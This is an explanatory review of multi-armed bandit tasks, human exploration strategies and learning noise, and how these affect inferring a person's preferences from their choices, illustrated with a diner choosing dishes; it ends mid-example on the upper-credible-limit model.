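# Modelling people as noisy or limited learners, and what this does to inferring their preferences

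## Bandit tasks, optimal learning and inferring what a person wants

People often find out what they like by trying things. Someone new to a restaurant has to order the curry and the soup to learn which they prefer. Suppose an observer sees every order, but not how much the person enjoyed the meal, and wants to infer their favourite dish. A regular who knows the menu may order soup three times running because it is their favourite, while a newcomer may do so because it was the first dish that turned out all right. The same orders are therefore much weaker evidence that soup is the favourite when they come from the newcomer.

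This problem draws on two bodies of research. Psychologists and statisticians study how people and algorithms learn by trial and error, often using simple experiments called bandit tasks. Economists and computer scientists study preference inference, or how to work out what someone wants from what they choose. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that most work on preference inference assumes the person already knows what they want.

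### The bandit task and the cost of learning

In a bandit task, a person repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm has an average reward that the person does not know at the start. Each pick brings a reward that varies randomly around the chosen arm's average, and the person learns nothing about the other arms. In the restaurant, the arms are dishes and the reward is enjoyment. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, the name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush wanted to study human learning with a machine that had two levers, each with its own random pay-off. They called it a two-armed bandit after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. William Thompson had already posed the problem in 1933 for medical trials, where the arms are treatments.

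In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars and the right one 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the left averages 4 dollars and the right 2. With ten pulls left, the player can stay with the left lever (exploitation) or try the right one again in case its low average was bad luck (exploration). How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how many choices remain. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013) illustrate this in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* with the choice of what to order at a restaurant. In a foreign city that one will never visit again, it makes sense to order something familiar, but at a new restaurant close to home, trying something unfamiliar is more worthwhile because one can order a good dish again many times.

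The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost, summed over rounds, by not always choosing the arm with the highest average. Write Δₐ for the gap between the best arm's average and that of arm a, and Nₐ(T) for the number of times the learner picks arm a in T rounds. The expected regret is then

R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)]

If soup is worth 7 on average and curry 6, a person who orders curry on twelve of fifty visits has a regret of 12. The person can't calculate this because they don't know the true averages, so Reverdy and colleagues treat regret as a tool of analysis, without direct psychological relevance.

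A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round, R(T)/T, falls to zero as T grows. A consistent learner may go on making mistakes for ever, provided that they become rare enough. How rare can they become? Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins answered this in 1985 with a lower bound, which Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, state as

lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σ Δₐ / Dₐ  (as T → ∞, summing over the inferior arms)

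Here Dₐ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm a and those of the best arm, which measures how easily one can tell the two apart from samples. Regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and faster when the inferior arms closely resemble the best one. If rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then Dₐ = Δₐ²/2σ², and the learner must pick each inferior arm about (2σ²/Δₐ²) log T times. With σ = 1 and a thousand rounds, that is about 55 picks for an arm with a gap of 0.5 and about 14 for an arm with a gap of 1.

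Lai and Robbins proved the bound for strategies that meet a stricter consistency condition than the one above, which requires regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the class. Some such condition is necessary, because a person who orders soup every time has no regret if soup happens to be best. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011) showed in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* that no logarithmic bound holds in general under the weaker, average-regret condition. Lai and Robbins's result also concerns only the very long run. Lattimore and Szepesvári remark that a strategy could satisfy even the strict condition and still pick the first arm for the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, so the bound is a poor guide to what someone should do with fifty meals.

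### How a learner's estimates change

A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over each arm's average reward and revises it after every reward. The simplest case is a dish that either pleases the learner or does not. The learner can summarise everything they know about the dish with a count of successes s and a count of trials n, and their estimated chance of being pleased is s/n. This is called a Beta–Bernoulli model because the belief is a Beta distribution and the yes-or-no reward is a Bernoulli variable. A learner with no prior opinion starts at s = 1 and n = 2, as if they had already had one good and one bad meal, which gives an estimate of 1/2. One good meal moves the counts to 2 and 3 and the estimate to 2/3. A bad meal after that brings the estimate back to 2/4, or 1/2.

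For graded enjoyment the standard choice is the Gaussian update. In the notation of Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, the learner has an estimate μ held with precision n (precision is one divided by the variance), sees a reward y of precision τ, and moves to

new μ = (nμ + τy) / (n + τ)

With μ = 5, n = 1 and τ = 1, a meal worth 8 raises the estimate to 6.5 and the precision to 2. A second meal worth 8 raises the estimate only to 7, because the learner now weighs it against more evidence.

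A little algebra turns this formula into

new μ = μ + [τ / (n + τ)] · (y − μ)

which is an instance of the delta rule, a common model of learning in psychology: new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error. In the example the learning rate is 1/2 for the first meal and 1/3 for the second, and it keeps shrinking. The Beta–Bernoulli update has the same form, with a rate of 1/(n + 1). Psychological models often hold the rate constant instead. At a constant rate of 0.3, the meal worth 8 moves an estimate of 5 to 5.9, and the hundredth meal counts for as much as the first did when it was new. Such a learner gradually forgets old meals and never quite settles. The plain delta rule also keeps no record of uncertainty, so a learner who has only the estimate cannot tell a dish they have eaten once from one they have eaten thirty times.

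### What "optimal" means

A learner who updates their beliefs correctly must still decide which arm to pick next. This problem has an exact solution if the learner keeps choosing forever, multiplies the value of a reward t rounds away by γᵗ (with γ below 1), and learns nothing about one arm from another. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that such a learner does best, averaged over their prior beliefs, by computing a number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, and always picking the arm with the highest index.

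Edwards defines the index through an imaginary choice between the arm in question and a safe one that pays a known amount λ every round. The learner may try the uncertain arm for as long as they like and then retire to the safe one for good. The index is the λ at which they are indifferent between starting to try and retiring at once. Take an untried dish with an estimate of 1/2 and γ = 0.9, and simplify by allowing only one trial before the learner settles permanently. The trial is worth 1/2 today. Half the time it goes well, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the learner stays with the dish; half the time they retire. Equating this with retiring immediately gives

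0.5 + 9 × (½ × ⅔ + ½ × λ) = 10λ

so λ is about 0.64. The untried dish is therefore worth ordering ahead of a safe one that pleases 60 per cent of the time, although the learner expects it to please only half the time. The true index is higher still, because a learner who may go on experimenting has more to gain.

Planning only one step ahead can also rank the options wrongly. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe someone who has a prize of 10 and can open two closed boxes, each at a cost of 1, but can keep only one prize. The first box holds 14 with probability one half and the second holds 18 with probability one fifth; otherwise they are empty. If the person could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected net gain of 1 against 0.6. But when both can be opened, the best plan starts with the second box and yields 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for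 starting with the first. The indices, 13 for the second box and 12 for the first, give the right order.

The optimality result holds only under narrow conditions, as Scully and Terenin acknowledge. It requires independent arms, and Lattimore and Szepesvári note that it fails under any discounting other than geometric. Most experiments have a fixed number of rounds, and for such tasks *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) describes the Gittins rule as only an approximation to the optimal design.

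Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard the index is to compute. It is defined by an indifference point, and finding that point means working backwards through everything the learner might yet see, for one value of λ after another. Reverdy and colleagues list this difficulty as a drawback of the index. Edwards thinks it is exaggerated. He computed indices for 5,151 states of a yes-or-no arm in just over four minutes, though he found Gaussian rewards much more demanding because the possible estimates form a continuum. The exact optimum for a fixed number of rounds is a separate calculation. For five yes-or-no arms and fifty rounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári count about 10¹¹ states, which would fit on a disk. No diner does calculations like these, and the optimum serves here as a benchmark for human learning rather than a description of it.

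### Simpler strategies

Models of human learners, and many practical algorithms, use rules that are far easier to follow. Five of them recur in what follows.

- An epsilon-greedy learner picks the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an arm at random.
- A win-stay-lose-shift learner repeats an arm after a reward and switches at random to another after none. The rule takes no account of anything before the last round.
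- In Thompson sampling the learner draws one plausible value for each arm from their current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm they know little about has widely scattered draws, so it sometimes comes out on top.
- With upper confidence bounds the learner adds to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as they gain experience of the arm, and picks the highest total. One common bonus is √(2 log t / n), for an arm picked n times in t rounds. After twelve meals, a dish that pleased on six occasions out of ten scores 0.6 + 0.70, and one that pleased on one out of two scores 0.5 + 1.58, so the learner orders the second.
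- Under the softmax or Boltzmann rule the learner picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature). Between values of 7 and 6, a temperature of 1 gives the better arm a 73 per cent chance and a temperature of 4 gives it 56 per cent.

These rules differ in the long run. With a fixed ε, an epsilon-greedy learner wastes a constant share of rounds on random picks, and a win-stay-lose-shift learner keeps leaving the best arm whenever it gives no reward, so neither is consistent. Suitable versions of Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds attain the Lai–Robbins bound. The upper-credible-limit (UCL) model of human choice combines two of the rules by adding softmax noise to a Bayesian version of the uncertainty bonus.

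### From choices back to preferences

The observer in the restaurant has the reverse problem of inferring what a person enjoys from what they order. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to recover a reward function from behaviour. The standard assumption is that the person is noisily optimal, meaning that they already know which arm is best and pick it most often, with random errors. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the person picks the best arm with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. With four dishes and ε = 0.1, that person orders their favourite with probability 0.925 on every visit, and each of the others with probability 0.025. Given enough visits, the dish ordered most often is almost certainly the favourite, so the observer only needs to count orders.

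An epsilon-greedy learner with the same ε starts with equal estimates for all four dishes, so it picks one at random on the first visit. If it picks soup and likes it, it orders soup on the second visit with probability 0.925, even if soup is the third-best dish on the menu. If it dislikes the soup, that probability is 0.025. The main difference is that a noisily optimal chooser picks each dish with a fixed probability, while a learner's probabilities change with experience that the observer does not see.

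As a result, the order of the choices matters. For a noisily optimal chooser, "curry, soup, soup, soup" and "soup, soup, soup, curry" are equivalent evidence, since only the totals count. If the person instead follows win-stay-lose-shift, the first sequence implies that the curry disappointed and the soup pleased at least twice. The second implies that the soup pleased twice and then disappointed, but gives no evidence about the quality of the curry.

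The softmax rule can describe either a noisily optimal chooser or a learner, which easily causes confusion. It describes a noisily optimal chooser when it is applied to the true average rewards, and a learner when it is applied to estimates that change with each reward. The noisily optimal chooser makes errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose little.

In all these models, a "preference" means only the average reward an arm gives the person, which is fixed throughout but unknown to them at the start. Chan and colleagues introduce their work by saying that preferences change with experience and time, but in their mathematics the averages stay fixed and only the person's knowledge of them changes.

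One may object that some preferences are formed in the course of choosing. A diner who orders the curry every week may come to love it out of habit, and someone asked to choose between two unfamiliar dishes may have no view until then, and form one that depends on how the menu presents them. In such cases there is no fixed average to discover or to measure regret against, and an observer who reports what the person "really" wanted all along is describing something that did not exist. The problem is worse if an assistant decides which dish arrives, as in the assistive bandit that Chan and colleagues study, because the assistant may then shape the taste it is meant to serve.

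It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a person is discovering fixed preferences or forming new ones. A diner who settles on the first decent dish may have acquired a taste for it, or may have stopped looking too early. In principle, one could test this by having two people with the same initial tastes try every dish many times, in different orders. They should end up agreeing if they were discovering fixed preferences, but might not if the order of tasting formed their preferences. The discovery model is most plausible where a reward depends little on what came before, as with money from a slot machine, and less plausible for food, music or a career.

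## Why people choose options they do not rate highest

Suppose a diner has ordered the soup and the curry several times each, and applying the delta rule without error to those meals gives an estimate of 6 for the soup and 5 for the curry. Tonight the diner orders the curry. Psychologists call this a non-greedy choice, because a greedy chooser always takes the option with the highest estimate. People make many such choices in bandit tasks, and there are three main explanations. The diner may want to learn more about the curry (directed exploration). They may have chosen partly at random (choice noise). Or they may have made errors in learning from earlier meals, so that they now rate the curry higher than those meals justify (learning noise).

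The difference matters when inferring the diner's tastes. If the diner ordered out of curiosity, the order is evidence that they know little about the curry, but hardly any evidence that they like it. If they ordered at random, an observer can conclude at most that the diner probably values the two dishes similarly. If they made a learning error, they believe the curry is better and will probably order it again tomorrow.

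### A formula for each explanation

Write Q for the estimated value of a dish and U for the diner's uncertainty about it. Under directed exploration, the diner orders the dish with the highest

Q + A · U

where A is the size of the information bonus. If U is 1 for the soup and 3 for the curry, the curry wins whenever A is above 0.5.

Under choice noise, the diner compares the estimates but adds a random number n to the comparison, and orders the curry if

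Q(curry) − Q(soup) + n > 0

The noise, n, takes a new value for every choice. If n follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule. Random exploration is the special case in which the spread of n grows when there is more to learn, though the noise still favours neither dish.

Learning noise enters earlier, when the diner updates their estimate after a meal with reward r:

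new Q = Q + α(r − Q) + ε

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a random error. The diner then orders the dish with the highest Q, so they do choose the option they rate highest. The choice looks non-greedy only to an outsider who calculates the estimates without ε.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of choices. When two dishes have equal estimates, a directed explorer tends to choose the less familiar one, and the tendency is stronger when many meals remain. Choice noise produces no such tendency, and an error tonight does not make an error tomorrow more likely. Learning errors come in runs, because tomorrow's choice starts from the same mistaken estimate. They should also persist if an experimenter reveals after every round what the other option would have yielded. Exploration of either kind is pointless in that case, though a careless person may still choose noisily.

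### The Horizon Task

In an ordinary bandit task, it is hard to tell whether someone avoids an arm because it has paid badly or because they know little about it. People pick good arms more often, so they tend to know least about the arms with low estimated rewards. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, introduced the Horizon Task, which removes this correlation.

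In each game a person chooses between two slot machines that give points. The experimenters dictate the first four picks. In an equal-information game the person plays each machine twice, and in an unequal-information game they play one machine once and the other three times. They then make either one or six free choices, and know in advance how many they will get. The analysis uses only the first free choice. Since the person had no say in the earlier picks, how much they know about a machine does not depend on how many points it gave per play.

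The horizon is the number of free choices. Exploring is pointless when only one choice is left, but it may be useful when there are six. The two situations differ only in their horizon, so the researchers measure exploration by the change in behaviour between them.

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, ran the task again and described the first free choice with the formula

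ΔQ = ΔR + A · ΔI + b + n

The person picks the right-hand machine if ΔQ is positive. ΔR is the right-hand machine's average reward so far minus the left-hand machine's. ΔI is +1 if the person has played the right-hand machine only once, −1 if they have played the left-hand machine only once, and 0 in equal-information games. A is the information bonus, b is a preference for one side of the screen, and n is logistic noise with standard deviation σ.

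Suppose the right-hand machine has paid 46 on its single play, the left-hand one has averaged 50 over three plays, so that ΔR is −4, and b is 0. With no bonus and a σ of 8, the person picks the right-hand machine 29 per cent of the time. Doubling σ to 16 raises this to 39 per cent, and further increases bring it closer to 50 per cent but never past it. A bonus of 6 with σ still at 8 raises it to 61 per cent, so a bonus, unlike noise, can make someone choose the machine with the lower average more than half the time. In equal-information games the bonus drops out, and only noise or a side preference can explain why someone picks the machine with the lower average.

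Wilson and colleagues found that people use both strategies. With the longer horizon, they looked for information more and chose more variably. Wang and Wilson replicated this with 65 students, after excluding 15 others who did not choose reliably better than chance. When participants had six choices left, they picked the less familiar machine more often in unequal-information games (t(64) = 6.92) and the lower-paying machine more often in equal-information games (t(64) = 7.99). These figures mean that the average increases were about 0.9 and 1.0 times the standard deviation of the increase across people, which is large for a psychological experiment. The fitted values of A and σ also rose with the horizon.

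Other work with the task suggests that directed and random exploration are separate processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links only directed exploration to how steeply people discount later rewards. That makes sense if directed exploration is a way to earn more later, since someone who cares little about later rewards has little reason to give up reward now for information.

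The horizon effect is less clear as evidence of curiosity. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave a shortened Horizon Task to 236 people and repeated it six weeks later with 175 of them. In both sessions, the preference for the less familiar machine again rose with the horizon. But in the long games alone, people hardly sought out the less familiar machine. The estimated weight on information was 0.32 in the first session (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.57) and −0.15 in the second (−0.45 to 0.13). Witte and colleagues conclude that people avoid the less familiar machine in short games and mostly stop avoiding it in long ones. If so, the horizon still changes how people treat uncertainty, but an observer who expects them to seek out unfamiliar options would be wrong about most of their choices.

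Perhaps these participants had little reason to explore. Witte and colleagues calculated that, with the rewards they used, trying the less familiar machine in a long game never changed which machine a person should think best. With rewards from an earlier study, it changed that judgement in 12.5 per cent of the relevant games and improved it in only 9.3 per cent. Their version was also harder in one respect, because participants had to remember the earlier rewards instead of seeing them on the screen. It is therefore unclear whether people would seek as little information in the original task.

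### Relative and total uncertainty

The Horizon Task varies information in coarse steps. Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, instead used the learner's uncertainty at each choice, and pointed out that two well-known algorithms use this uncertainty differently.

Imagine a graph of how often someone picks arm 1 against how much better they estimate it to be than arm 2. The result is an S-shaped curve. Someone who adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate shifts the whole curve sideways whenever one arm is less certain than the other. Thompson sampling changes its steepness. To see why, recall that a Thompson sampler draws a plausible value for each arm and picks the higher draw. If the beliefs are Gaussian with means Q₁ and Q₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between the draws is also Gaussian, with mean

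V = Q₁ − Q₂

and standard deviation

TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The learner therefore picks arm 1 with probability Φ(V/TU), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Greater total uncertainty flattens this curve, so the learner more often picks the arm with the lower estimate.

Gershman's model combines both effects in a probit regression, which passes a weighted sum through Φ to obtain a probability:

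P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁ · V + w₂ · RU + w₃ · V/TU)

RU is the relative uncertainty, σ₁ − σ₂. A positive w₂ indicates directed exploration, and a positive w₃ indicates random exploration, because the learner gives less weight to differences in value when total uncertainty is high. w₁ is the weight on value that doesn't depend on uncertainty. If w₂ and w₃ are both zero, the model describes a person with a constant level of choice noise.

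Suppose all three weights are 0.5, arm 1 is the curry, and its estimate is one point below the soup's. If the diner knows both dishes well, with standard deviations of 0.5, they order the curry 11 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they order it 25 per cent of the time, and the increase comes entirely from random exploration. If the diner is less sure of the curry than of the soup, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, they order the curry 41 per cent of the time, mostly because of the bonus.

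In two experiments, Gershman found evidence that people use both directed and random exploration. Relative and total uncertainty each helped to predict choices, and the hybrid model fitted better than either algorithm alone. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) found that a sample of 985 people also used both, along with undirected exploration, which does not track uncertainty.

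V and V/TU always have the same sign and differ only to the extent that total uncertainty varies, so it may be hard to tell from a regression which of them a person is responding to. Witte and colleagues had this problem when they fitted the three-weight model to a similar two-armed task. In the first session they estimated w₃ at 0.60, w₂ at 0.10 and w₁ at −0.01. (The weights have different units, so the first two figures do not show that random exploration was six times as important.) Taken literally, these estimates mean that people responded to differences in value only relative to total uncertainty. But when Witte and colleagues simulated choices from the fitted model and fitted it again to those choices, the estimates of w₁ and w₃ had a correlation of −0.79, which means that a higher value of one could make up for a lower value of the other. After they removed the V/TU term, w₁ became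 clearly positive, at 0.13, and w₂ rose slightly to 0.15. The evidence for directed exploration in this task therefore did not depend on which model they used, but the same choices could be interpreted either as random exploration or as an ordinary response to value with constant noise.

A better test varies the two kinds of uncertainty independently. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, 31 people chose between arms labelled "safe" or "risky". A safe arm always paid the same amount within a block of trials, while a risky arm's payments varied around a fixed average. Swapping a risky–safe pair for a safe–risky one reverses the relative uncertainty but leaves the total unchanged, so it should shift the choice curve without changing its slope. Replacing two safe arms with two risky ones raises the total but leaves the arms equally uncertain,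 so it should flatten the curve without shifting it. The study reports that relative uncertainty guided directed exploration and total uncertainty guided random exploration. This is stronger evidence for the distinction than a regression on a task where the two uncertainties rise and fall together.

People do not always seek uncertainty. Witte and colleagues also used a "restless" task, in which the average rewards of four arms drift over 200 choices. The uncertainty bonus there was negative, at −0.41 in the first session and −0.47 in the second, although their simulations indicated that seeking out uncertain arms would have earned people more. In the two-armed task, too, the bonus turned negative after about five choices. Earlier findings conflict on whether people approach or avoid uncertainty, and *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* argues that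 they do both. It also notes that some of the avoidance arises because a person who wants the highest immediate reward usually has to pass over the options they know least about. A negative bonus may therefore come from an aversion to the unknown or from a wish to earn points now.

### Errors in learning

The models so far assume that people update their estimates exactly and that any randomness enters when they choose. Findling and colleagues (2019) questioned this. In their model, each update goes slightly wrong:

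new Q = Q + α(r − Q) + ε, where ε has a standard deviation of ζ · |r − Q|

The error grows with the surprise. A meal that is just as good as expected barely changes the estimate, while a surprising one leads to a large correction that may be far too large or too small. The person then chooses between options by applying a softmax rule with temperature τ to the estimates. If ζ is zero, the model reduces to the usual delta rule with softmax choice, and if τ is close to zero, all the variability comes from learning.

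Fitting the model is harder than fitting a plain softmax. An analyst who knows the rewards can calculate an exact learner's estimates, but a noisy learner could have formed many different estimates from the same rewards. The analyst has to consider many possible sequences of errors and give more weight to those that make the person's later choices likely. The analyst can separate the two sources of noise by looking at how long a deviation lasts. If a person chooses against the calculated estimates on one round and follows them again on the next, choice noise is the better explanation. If they keep choosing against the estimates until new rewards bring them back, the data favour learning noise.

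Findling and colleagues found that learning noise accounted for most of the choices in which people picked an option they did not rate highest. They also found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and pupil dilation after a reward predicted how much learning varied from trial to trial. They concluded that most of the variability in people's choices comes from the limited precision of learning rather than from exploration.

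The result concerns tasks in which average rewards change over time, so the exact share may not apply to a restaurant with a constant menu. In these tasks the learner has to keep the learning rate high, which keeps adding new errors to the estimates. If the averages are fixed, a good learner lowers the rate as evidence accumulates. Whether the errors also shrink depends on how they arise. If they come from computing the update as a whole, a smaller update should bring a smaller error. In the formula above, however, ε depends only on the surprise, so lowering the learning rate does not shrink it, and a dish that varies in quality keeps causing surprises.

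Learning noise and choice noise also respond differently to circumstances. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports that participants chose more variably but learned more precisely in a condition with more unexpected uncertainty than in two others. The researchers simulated the fitted learner with and without each kind of noise to estimate how much reward that noise lost. They wanted to test whether people adjust each kind of noise according to this loss, as one would expect if precise learning takes effort and variable choice has some use. Someone who fits only a softmax to such data describes both kinds of noise with a single number, which might change little between conditions even when both kinds have changed.

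### Why a softmax misdescribes a noisy learner

Softmax noise is drawn anew for each choice, but an error in learning stays in the person's estimate of an arm's value and affects every choice that follows. The error shrinks only when the person tries that arm again. With a constant learning rate α, an error of size ε shrinks to (1 − α)ᵏε after k more tries. At α = 0.3, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34.

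Suppose the diner, who rates the soup 6 and the curry 5, has a bowl of soup worth 4. An exact learner with α = 0.3 would lower the soup to 5.4 and keep ordering it. The diner overreacts by a further point and lowers it to 4.4. The curry now rates higher, so the diner orders it on the next five visits. It is worth about 5 each time, so the two estimates stay where they are. The observer's calculation still has the soup at 5.4, so the observer counts five wrong choices in a row, although the diner made only one mistake, when updating the soup's estimate.

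Under a softmax model with a temperature of 0.5, the diner has a 31 per cent chance of ordering the curry on each visit and about a 0.3 per cent chance of ordering it five times in a row. The fitting procedure has to raise the temperature to make this sequence more likely, but even at an infinite temperature, where the diner chooses between the two dishes at random, the chance is only 3 per cent. The fitted model therefore describes someone who hardly cares which dish they get, even though the diner cared throughout and always ordered the dish they believed was better.

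The mistake becomes more serious when the observer does not see the rewards and has to infer the diner's tastes. All five orders follow from an overreaction to one bowl of soup, so they should count for little more than one order. An observer who treats them as independent choices by someone who knows the menu will take them as substantial evidence that the diner prefers curry.

If the diner overrates a dish, they order it again and discover that it is worse than they thought, but if they underrate it, they stop ordering it and have no chance to find out. Learning errors therefore do not simply average out over many visits, and may leave a person with lasting false beliefs about dishes they gave up early. Choice noise would help here, because the diner would occasionally order the soup at random and taste it again.

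Runs of the same choice can also come from a habit of repeating the last choice, or from starting to forget the rewards of an option after leaving it. Runs therefore don't prove learning noise, and a fair test has to allow for these other causes. A habit of repeating depends on past choices regardless of their rewards, whereas learning errors should begin after surprising rewards, so an analyst who sees the rewards can in principle tell the two apart. An observer who sees only the choices has much less evidence for telling them apart.

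### Is the noise really random?

All these models treat whatever they cannot predict as noise. If a diner always orders curry on cold days, and the analyst has no record of the weather, the fitted noise will be large even though the behaviour is not random. Fitted noise might generally measure how much the model leaves out.

Wang and Wilson tested this directly by giving their participants the same game twice. Several minutes after a game, the same four forced picks and rewards came up again, and the participants did not know it was a repeat. If people departed from the formula because they followed some unknown rule based on what they saw in the game, they should make the same choice both times. If the departures were random, the two choices should differ at a predictable rate. Someone who picks the lower-paying machine with probability p should choose differently in a fraction 2p(1 − p)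 of the pairs, which is 32 per cent when p is 20 per cent.

The participants' behaviour lay between these extremes. They contradicted themselves often, and more so with the longer horizon, but less often than purely random noise would imply. Wang and Wilson split the noise in the formula into a part that stays the same when a game is repeated and a part that varies. They estimated that the constant part makes up about 14 per cent of the variance, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 29 per cent.

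This figure is a lower bound, for two reasons. First, in tests on simulated data, Wang and Wilson's method underestimated the standard deviation of the constant part by about 32 per cent. A rough correction for that alone would raise its share to about a quarter. Second, the remaining variance is "random" only in the sense that it did not depend on what the person saw in that game. Wang and Wilson mention that it may include the effects of where people looked or what they remembered from previous games. It also includes learning noise. If someone misjudges a machine's average differently each time they see the same rewards, their choices will disagree between the two games just as if they had chosen at random. The repeated games therefore show that a missing rule in the formula explains some of the noise, and probably not most of it, but they do not distinguish errors in learning from errors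 in choice.

Both parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion when the horizon lengthened. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may simply give less weight to the rewards seen so far when many choices remain, with no change in the noise itself. In their formula, this means multiplying the reward difference ΔR by a factor β below 1. Dividing the whole formula by β then leaves the choices the same, because only the sign of ΔQ matters, but makes all the noise 1/β times as large. Someone who gives reward half as much weight is thus indistinguishable from someone with twice the noise, bonus and side preference. Preference inference has the same problem, since choices alone can't distinguish a person with weak preferences from a person with strong preferences and a lot of noise.

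### Whether the measures describe a person

Correcting for someone's way of exploring would be easier if an observer could measure it once and use the result in other settings. Recent evidence mostly suggests that this does not work.

Witte and colleagues measured how stable the estimates were over six weeks using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if differences between people are exactly preserved from one session to the next and close to 0 if they are not preserved. The correlation for directed exploration was 0.30 in the Horizon Task and 0.51 in both the restless and the two-armed task. For the weight people gave to estimated value, it was 0.11 in the Horizon Task and 0.47 in the other two. The Horizon Task had the lowest correlations partly because its measures are differences between long and short games, and a difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either. A simple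 count of how often someone switched arms was more stable, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.69.

Agreement between tasks was even worse. People's levels of directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless tasks, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon Task and the other two. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* compared a wider range of behavioural measures of exploration and also found very little evidence that they agree.

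Some of this is a measurement problem, and better models help. When Witte and colleagues dropped the V/TU term, used only the long games of the Horizon Task, and extracted what the three tasks had in common, they found a stable trait of responding to value, which correlated at 0.78 between sessions. In a model with both strategies, they could extract a common factor for directed exploration only from the second session, and it depended mainly on the restless task, where people on average avoided uncertainty. The value factor correlated at 0.37 with working memory, so it may partly reflect how well people keep track of rewards.

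Neither factor predicted how curious or anxious people said they were. This fits poorly with the finding of Fan and colleagues, whose much larger study linked bodily symptoms of anxiety to less directed exploration. Witte and colleagues suspect that some of the links to psychiatric traits in earlier work came from quirks of single tasks and differences in working memory.

Low reliability of this kind does not undermine the average effects. An experiment can rank individuals badly and still show that people in general choose more variably when more choices remain. The evidence for that effect is good, and there is reasonable evidence that people treat arms differently depending on how uncertain each arm's payoff is. But a score from a slot-machine game is not a reliable guide to how much a particular diner explores. An observer would do better to estimate this from the diner's own orders,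 with a wide margin for error.

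## The upper-credible-limit model of human choice in Gaussian bandits

The formulas in the previous section describe curiosity and noise in a single choice. The upper-credible-limit (UCL) model of Reverdy and colleagues combines such parts into a complete learner. It specifies what a person believes before the first choice, how each reward changes those beliefs, and how the person picks the next arm. The algorithm's regret has provable limits, so the model also helps to explain when a curious, noisy learner does well and when one gets stuck.

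In the paper's title, "generalized Gaussian" bandits are a family of three tasks with Gaussian rewards: the standard bandit task, a version with a cost for switching arms, and a version in which the arms lie on a graph and the person can only move to a neighbouring one. The term should not be confused with the generalised normal distribution, a family of bell-shaped curves with adjustable tails. Noise in the person's choices follows a softmax rule.

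The model is meant to capture five features of human choice that psychologists had reported.

| Feature of human choice | Part of the model that carries it |
|---|---|
| People bring expectations from earlier experience | The prior mean and variance of each arm's average reward |
| They value information about uncertain arms | A bonus proportional to the uncertainty |
| Their choices are noisy | A softmax rule applied to the scores |
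| They explore differently when more choices remain | The probability level that sets the size of the bonus |
| They learn which arms resemble one another | Correlations between arms in the prior |

The model leaves out learning noise.

### How the learner scores an arm

Before the first choice, the learner's belief about an arm's average reward is Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Single rewards vary around the true average with a known standard deviation σᵣ. After n picks of the arm with an average reward of m, the belief has

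mean μ = (n₀μ₀ + nm) / (n₀ + n)

variance σ² = σᵣ² / (n₀ + n)

where n₀ = σᵣ²/σ₀². This is the Gaussian update from the first section in another form. The prior counts as much as n₀ imaginary rewards of size μ₀, so a learner with σᵣ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.5 starts as if they had already eaten the dish four times. An uninformative prior has an infinite σ₀, which makes n₀ zero.

On round t the learner gives each arm the score

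Q = μ + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Kt))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and K is a constant, which Reverdy and colleagues set to √(2πe), or about 4.13. The score is an upper credible limit because the learner believes there is only a probability of 1/(Kt) that the arm's true average lies above it. The reason for making this probability shrink like 1/t is that it roughly matches the chance of a mistake on round t. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T.

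Suppose σᵣ is 1 and the prior is uninformative. The learner has picked arm A four times, with an average of 0.6, and arm B once, with a reward of 0.3. On the sixth round 1/(Kt) is about 0.040, so the multiplier Φ⁻¹(0.960) is about 1.75. The standard deviations are 1/√4 = 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which gives

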